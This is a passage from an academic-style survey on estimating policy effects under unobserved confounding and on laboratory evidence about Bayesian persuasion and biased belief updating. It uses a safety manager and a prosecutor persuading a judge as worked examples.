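|---|---|---|
| A | 1.35 | −0.15 |
| B | 1.25 | −0.25 |

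Under A, the average score is 0.7 × 1.35 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.9 for trusting workers and 0.3 × 1.35 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3 for distrustful ones, which match their true compliance rates. The manager finds the scores without knowing the workers' types. He chooses them so that the average score equals the compliance rate both among workers with a favourable note and among the rest. He then averages the scores over all workers, which gives 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B.

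This gives the same answers as the matrix formula but also works for continuous variables. Miao and colleagues find the scores in that case by solving an integral equation. If a proxy has more values than there are types, several sets of scores may fit, but under Miao and colleagues' conditions they all give the same effect.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use bridge functions for POMDPs in general. They replace the constant starting belief with a real measurement taken before the first action. Their method requires that bridge functions exist and that the history and the first measurement are informative enough to determine the average effect of the hidden state. Their main contribution is statistical. They rotate the parts of the data so that every record serves in both stages of the estimation, instead of splitting the data once and using one half for each stage. In a simulation with two steps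 and a hidden factor with two values, this reduced the mean squared error in recovering the next observation from 0.175 to 0.096 with 120 records and from 0.077 to 0.025 with 1,920. The simulation did not measure the value of a strategy.

Bridge functions alone aren't enough for the persuasion model. Two workers with the same history have the same observation and therefore the same score, so the scores can't average 0.9 for one type and 0.3 for the other. The manager needs separate readings of whatever the history doesn't show. If a worker's type and history completely determine her belief, only the type is hidden, and two answers from her first week can be enough. He applies the correction in each round to workers with the same history. If her belief also depends on chance, he needs readings of the belief too, which he could get by asking workers every morning how busy they expect the day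 to be.

Tennenholtz and colleagues describe such a model, the decoupled POMDP, which separates what the records contain from what they omit. The hidden part produces its own noisy observations, so the matrices need to be only as large as the number of hidden values. They tested it on ten million simulated medical histories of four steps each, in which a doctor's mood and her impression of the patient influenced both treatment and outcome. In a typical case, their estimate stayed accurate as the confounding grew stronger, while ordinary reweighting became more biased and eventually ranked the worse policy higher. They also searched for harder cases and found one in which the matrices were nearly non-invertible and the estimates became erratic, and another in which reweighting was unbiased despite the confounding.

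*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a clinical application in which earlier and current observations of patients serve as the two proxies. The method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of the test cases where simpler methods failed.

### Recovering the types from repeated behaviour

A worker's type never changes, so a long record of her behaviour may reveal it. Sood and Shah treat hidden confounders as types mixed together in the data and review methods for separating them.

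Suppose the manager has records of many rounds for each worker, and each worker stayed under one policy. Under B, 80% of workers would comply about 80% of the time and the rest about 20% of the time. Under A, 20% would comply about 90% of the time and the rest about 30%. If he assumes that the more compliant group is the same type under both policies, he can work out that half of all workers belong to it. He then weights the two groups equally and gets average compliance of 60% for A and 50% for B. This method needs no proxies, but it does need enough rounds to tell the groups apart and compliance rates that don't drift as workers learn.

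### Bounds on what confounding could hide

A manager with no proxies and few rounds can still ask how strong the confounding would have to be to change his conclusion. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the strength of confounding by assuming that knowing a worker's hidden trait changes the odds that she received a given policy by at most a factor of Γ. In the compliance example, the odds of receiving A are 1 to 4 for trusting workers, 4 to 1 for distrustful ones and even overall, so Γ is 4.

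If a share *e* of workers received a policy, each of their records may deserve a weight anywhere between *e* + (1 − *e*)/Γ and *e* + (1 − *e*)Γ. With *e* = 0.5 and Γ = 4, these limits are 0.625 and 2.5. The weights must average 1, so at most 20% of the records can have the higher one. For the highest possible compliance under A, the manager gives it to workers who complied:

0.2 × 2.5 + 0.22 × 0.625 ≈ 0.638.

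For the lowest, he gives it to workers who didn't, which leaves 0.42 × 0.625 ≈ 0.263. The same calculation for B gives a range from 0.425 to 0.8. Each range contains the true value for its policy, but the ranges overlap, so the manager can't tell from the records which policy is better. They overlap only when Γ exceeds about 1.8. If the manager were sure that the confounding was weaker than that, he would wrongly conclude that B was better.

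Much therefore depends on Γ, which the manager can't learn from the records. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing Γ by comparing the hidden trait with recorded ones. The manager leaves out one recorded trait at a time, such as seniority, and sees how much this changes the estimated odds of receiving each policy. He then assumes that the hidden trait matters about as much. Jin and colleagues also suggest comparing the results with bounds from another source, such as a randomised offer of the treatment.

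A cautious manager can also choose wrongly. With Γ = 4, B has the better worst case, so a manager who compared worst cases would choose B. If he insisted on a guaranteed improvement over the present 55%, he would change nothing.

In simulations by Hess and colleagues with strong confounding (Γ = 8), their policy beat random assignment by 0.66, while standard methods that ignored confounding beat it by only 0.07. With weaker confounding (Γ = 2), the standard methods did better, beating random assignment by about 1.3, compared with 1.12 for Hess and colleagues' policy.

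### Wide ranges and clear rankings

One policy can be certain to do better than another even when their ranges of possible compliance overlap widely. Suppose the manager knew how each type responds but not how many workers are of each type. Compliance could be anywhere from 30% to 90% under A and from 20% to 80% under B, but A would be 10 percentage points better whatever the mixture, because the same unknown share affects both. *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about bridge functions and gives a condition under which one policy is certain to be better than another.

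They also tested an inadequate proxy by simulating a system with four hidden states in which one proxy had only two values. A cautious method, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimated value, did worse with more data. Its average loss compared with the best of six policies rose from 0.095 with 2,000 records to 0.18 with 128,000. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate, without a penalty, reduced the loss to zero.

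The result depended heavily on which policies were available. When Sayah Varg and colleagues added a policy that imitated past behaviour, the cautious method's loss fell to 0.036. In five new systems, the loss fell from 0.26 to 0.04 on average, but past behaviour was good in most of these systems. When they swapped the rewards of the two actions, adding the imitating policy made the cautious method do worse in four of the five systems and no better in the other.

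A manager who can run a trial can avoid most of these difficulties, as Vurankaya and Topcu's sender does by experimenting on new receivers. If he assigns A and B at random, workers' types no longer affect which policy each worker gets. With 1,000 workers, the manager would then have about a 99.9% chance of seeing higher compliance under A.

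## What people do in persuasion experiments

The safety manager could try policies on workers to see how they respond. Economists have run similar experiments with paid subjects. Most of the cases above assume that the sender finds his best policy and that the receiver consistently makes one known mistake. The experiments test both assumptions.

### The prosecutor's problem in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, had students play a version of the prosecutor's problem. The design and results described here come from the working paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019). An urn holds two blue balls and one red one, and one ball is drawn. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. Red corresponds to guilt, with a prior of 1/3. The sender's best policy is to send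 a red message for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. The receiver's posterior after a red message is then 1/2, and she should guess red in two thirds of all rounds.

The 384 subjects, all undergraduates at New York University, played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten. There were six versions of the game. The sender's announced policy was binding with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and if it wasn't binding, he could change it after seeing the ball. He could send any message in half of the versions, but only a true coloured message or a neutral one in the rest. With full commitment the truth requirement should make no difference, because he can send the neutral message for every red ball and half of the blue ones.

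Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a sender is by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. The correlation is 0 if the sender reveals nothing and 1 if he reveals everything.

| Chance that the policy is binding | Any message: theory | Any message: observed | True or neutral: theory | True or neutral: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
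| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment makes senders more informative when they can lie and less informative when they cannot, as the theory predicts. But with full commitment, senders revealed less than predicted when they could lie and more than predicted when they could not.

Senders varied widely around the average of 0.34. About 35% of the policies revealed almost nothing, 18% revealed almost everything and 25% were fairly close to the best policy. The rest followed no clear pattern. Fréchette and colleagues call many of the uninformative senders "commitment-blind", because they send the red message whatever the ball's colour, as a sender would if he could still change his mind. When coloured messages must be true, the same blindness leads a sender to reveal everything, so it can explain both too little and too much disclosure. In the version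 with an 80% chance of commitment, which shows how the same sender behaves with and without commitment, 30% of the policies were commitment-blind.

All the earlier cases assume that the sender can find his best strategy. A prosecutor who ignores his power to commit would get no convictions from either a Bayesian judge or a conservative one.

### How receivers respond to a message

Another 70 subjects played a simpler version with full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the correct posterior on red was above 1/2, and 11% of the time when it was below 1/2. A Bayesian would have guessed red every time in the first case and never in the second.

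Most receivers were nonetheless consistent. For 89% of them, more than four fifths of their guesses fit a rule of guessing red if the posterior was above a personal threshold and blue otherwise. A quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the one a Bayesian would have shown in the same rounds. Some of the others were too sceptical and some too easily convinced. This fits a model in which the sender faces a mixture of distortion functions better than one in which the sender faces a single known rule.

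The colour of the message itself also affected receivers' guesses. At posteriors of 1/2 or more, they guessed red 62% of the time after a red message and 38% after a blue one. If their beliefs followed a distortion function, the colour would have no effect once the correct posterior was fixed, so no such function fully describes these receivers.

Fréchette and colleagues also estimate the sender's best policy against the receivers he actually faced. With full commitment and free messages, that policy has an informativeness of 0.60 instead of 0.50. By the formula for the correlation, he should send the red message for about 37% of blue balls instead of half of them, which raises the posterior to about 0.57. So the margin that earlier sections recommended to a cautious prosecutor helps against real people, though the subjects erred in the opposite direction.

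People do better when the task is easier. Nguyen (2017) tested Kamenica and Gentzkow's model by having senders put coloured cards into coloured envelopes and receivers guess the card from the envelope. Lu (2017), in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, reports that receivers guessed optimally more than 90% of the time. In pilot sessions, senders seemed to choose at random among the six policies available. Fréchette and colleagues report, however, that in Nguyen's 2017 working paper a large fraction of senders chose the best policy given how receivers behaved. They also describe an experiment by Aristidou and colleagues (2019) with an even simpler task, in which senders came close to the theory on average and gained more by designing information than by offering money.

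### The weight people give to priors and evidence

The usual test of updating uses two urns with different mixes of balls. The experimenter picks an urn with probabilities the subject knows, draws from it and asks the subject how likely each urn is to be the one picked. Researchers use the answers to estimate the two exponents in Grether's rule, α on the prior and β on the evidence.

Kobayashi cites a survey by Benjamin (2019) for two laboratory findings, underreaction to evidence (β below 1) and base-rate neglect (α below 1). Pooled data from 16 papers show both. Across samples of all sizes, the estimate of β is 0.20, or 0.38 when subjects were paid for accuracy. When subjects saw only one ball, the average β is higher, at 0.70 overall and 0.86 with payment. The estimate of α is 0.60 overall and 0.43 with payment. In eight papers where subjects updated after each of several draws, the averages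 are 0.53 for β and 0.88 for α.

Putting these estimates into the formula for the standard prosecutor gives his best conviction rate against a judge who behaves like the average subject. The pooled α comes from samples of all sizes, so the single-ball rows are approximate.

| Type of experiment | α | β | Best conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ball, paid | 0.43 | 0.86 | 75.8% |
| Single ball, all | 0.60 | 0.70 | 63.9% |
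| Any sample size, paid | 0.43 | 0.38 | 56.8% |
| Successive draws | 0.88 | 0.53 | 47.1% |
| Any sample size, all | 0.60 | 0.20 | 35.5% |

The conviction rate depends on the ratio of the two exponents, so although all five judges neglect base rates and underweight evidence, the first is much easier to exploit than a Bayesian and the last is much harder. If the prosecutor used a policy designed for the first judge on any of the others, he would get no convictions.

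An average may also not describe any individual subject. Several experiments found that between a third and a half of subjects do not change their belief after a signal. Suppose 40% of judges ignore all evidence and the rest are Bayesian. Their average belief is the same as that of a conservative judge with χ = 0.4. A prosecutor who planned for such a judge would aim for a posterior of 0.633 and expect to convict 47.4% of defendants. He would convict only 28.4%, while the textbook policy would convict 36%.

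### Why people underreact

A 1968 experiment by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards supports the view that people apply Bayes' rule to a wrong model. They asked 24 students how likely various samples from an urn were, and separately what each sample implied about the urn. The students overestimated how often unusual samples occur, especially when the samples were larger. Their inferences were close to what Bayes' rule implies given these beliefs.

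This explanation does not easily account for why subjects underreact even to a single draw. Someone who knows that 60% of the balls in an urn are red presumably knows that one draw is red with probability 0.6. Some of the error must therefore lie in how subjects combine the evidence with the prior, or in a reluctance to report extreme beliefs.

The form of the evidence matters as well as its strength. If one urn is two thirds red and the other is one third red, drawing two red balls out of two is as informative as drawing 51 out of 100, because only the surplus of red balls over other balls counts. Most people find the first sample much more convincing. In problems posed by Kahneman and Tversky (1972), the median subject gave the mostly red urn a probability of 68% after four red balls out of six, 70% after eight out of twelve and 70% after 40 out of 60. The correct figures are 80%, 94% and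 almost 100%.

This also fails de Clippel and Zhang's test, since evidence with the same likelihood ratio leads to different beliefs. It suggests that a prosecutor who can choose between a small unanimous sample and a large divided one of equal strength should present the small one, a tactic their model leaves out.

### When people overreact

Underreaction is common but not universal. Griffin and Tversky (1992) showed subjects samples with seven to ten balls of one colour. When that colour made up 60% of one urn and 25% of the other, the median subject who saw a sample with ten balls of that colour was 90% confident that it came from the first urn. The correct answer was 99.9%. When the shares were 60% and 50%, the median was 85% and the correct answer was 80%. Neither conservative updating nor Grether's rule with a single β can produce both results.

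*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) attributes such patterns to limited attention. In its model, people start from a typical signal strength and adjust it too little for the features of the case in front of them. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, they can become too sensitive to one of them and overreact to both weak and strong signals. A series of experiments supports the model.

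Overreaction to weak signals would help the media owner in the previous section on correlation neglect. His outlets are barely better than chance, so if readers took each report too seriously, he would need a smaller majority of false reports.

Evidence from real courts also points to overreaction. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, study Norwegian trial judges whose sentences went to appeal. Chance determines which panel hears an appeal, and some panels reverse more sentences than others, so Bhuller and Sigstad can separate the effect of a reversal from the quality of the original decision. After a reversal, judges change how often they impose prison sentences in later cases by more than Bayes' rule would justify.

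In Grether's rule, this looks like a β above 1, whereas laboratory experiments usually find a β below 1. But a judge learns from a reversal how a higher court sees her sentencing, not whether a particular defendant is guilty. She may also dislike being reversed for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. The study shows that experienced judges depart from the Bayesian benchmark, but a prosecutor could not use it to predict how they weigh forensic evidence.

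### Evidence that arrives in pieces

The prosecutor who presented evidence in instalments relied on the judge to update her beliefs separately after each message. The pooled experimental evidence favours this assumption over the alternative that she combines all the messages before updating. Kraemer and Weber (2004), for example, showed some subjects a single sample of five signals, three favouring one state and two favouring the other. Other subjects saw the three favourable signals together, then the two unfavourable ones. The two groups' average beliefs differed, though only marginally.

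But the gain from instalments may be small. With the averages for successive draws, α = 0.88 and β = 0.53, sending an empty message before the real one raises the best conviction rate only from 47.1% to 50.3%. The gain was nearly 11 percentage points against the invented judge with α = 0.5. Subjects in several experiments also gave extra weight to the earliest signals, whereas base-rate neglect implies that older evidence gets less weight.

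### Reports that share a source

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked subjects to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated signals. Some subjects saw four independent signals. Others saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged the first signal with one of the other three. These subjects knew how the reports were made and could have worked out all four signals.

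Suppose the signals are 100, 60, 60 and 60. The correct estimate is their average, 70. The second group would see 100, 80, 80 and 80, and anyone who averaged these numbers would answer 85, giving the first signal a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4.

Many subjects made roughly this mistake, though many others avoided it. Most could do the math but approached the problem the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the shared signal improved their estimates considerably.

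The result supports Levy and colleagues' model for only some people. A prosecutor would therefore seldom be sure enough of the judge to risk using two copies of a report, especially as a defence lawyer could easily point out the connection. But these subjects knew about the shared source. Even a careful receiver can't correct for a shared source they don't know about, so the experiment probably understates the danger when the source is hidden. The experiment also used reports that repeated a signal, so it doesn't test the media owner's scheme of making his outlets contradict each other.

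### Competing causal stories

Burkovskaya and Starkov cite two experiments, by Kendall and Charles (2022) and Barron and Fries (2025), which show that causal stories supplied by someone else change people's beliefs. This supports the premise shared by the business school's campaign and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model. The two theories disagree about which rule people use to choose between stories, and the experiments don't settle that question.

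In Ambuehl and Thysen's (2025) experiment, subjects who could not identify the correct model sometimes chose the one that fitted best and sometimes reasoned about the worst case. Choosing the best fit is Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule, while worst-case reasoning more closely resembles that of Burkovskaya and Starkov's sophisticated receiver.

Aina and Schneider (2026) found that subjects do not weigh models as a Bayesian would, and that many rely entirely on the best-fitting one. This matters in the earlier example of the coin toss, where the judge convicts because the prosecutor's story gives heads a probability of 0.6 and her own gives it only 0.5. If she had considered the two stories equally likely beforehand, and weighed them by Bayes' rule, she would give the prosecutor's a weight of 0.6 / 1.1. Averaging the beliefs that the two stories lead to, 0.5 and 0.3, would put her belief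 in guilt at

6/11 × 0.5 + 5/11 × 0.3 ≈ 0.41,

and she would acquit.

Burkovskaya and Starkov also cite Kendall and Oprea (2024), who found that forming a model takes mental effort. This gives the sender an advantage if he offers a ready-made story. The same finding makes the sophisticated receiver less realistic, because she has to think of every other diagram that fits the data.

### Whether a sender can rely on a bias

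Some errors persist when experimental conditions change. Ambuehl and colleagues cite experiments in which raising the stakes by orders of magnitude reduced biases only slightly or not at all. They also cite studies of causal learning over days or weeks, whose qualitative results often match those from a single session.

The size and even the direction of an error are less stable. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, note that people tend to underweight both the prior and the evidence, by amounts that vary with the person and the situation. Wording can matter too. When subjects estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, they often ignore how rare the disease is. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) explained that benign cysts can cause false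 positives. Subjects who read it were less prone to base-rate neglect.

A defence lawyer could do the same by explaining how innocent people get matching fibres on their coats. A prosecutor who had measured the judge's α in a problem without such an explanation would then overestimate how easy the judge is to persuade.

The sender would also need to measure the bias of the particular person he faces, which takes a lot of data. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), an experiment designed to identify individuals' biases, collected 60 belief reports from each of 88 participants, two in each of 30 tasks. A prosecutor rarely has that much data on a judge. If he needs to know only the general direction of her error, he can start with a cautious policy and adjust it based on her verdicts, as in Pan and colleagues' method for a conservative receiver.

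### Experiments nobody seems to have run

No experiment seems to have measured a receiver's bias and then let a sender who knew about it design her information. Fréchette and colleagues came close by calculating the best policy against real receivers, but their senders had to learn from experience how receivers behaved.

*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) studies whether senders anticipate receivers' motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true, on politically charged questions. In its main experiment, senders and receivers affect each other's payoffs, and senders state how they expect receivers to update. A second experiment measures what senders believe about receivers' motivated reasoning and whether they want information about the receivers. Senders would have to anticipate the bias before they could design a signalling policy around it.

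There also seems to be no experiment in which a sender commits to a signalling policy while a confounder stays hidden from the receiver. The closest is Degan and colleagues' test of selective sampling, but the evaluators knew the researcher might manipulate the trial, and the researcher could not commit. The fibre case would be simple to run with urns, using one hidden draw to determine both the colour the receiver has to guess and the test result the sender reports. Telling only some receivers how the two are related would show whether the others mistake presence for guilt, and whether senders learn to exploit them.
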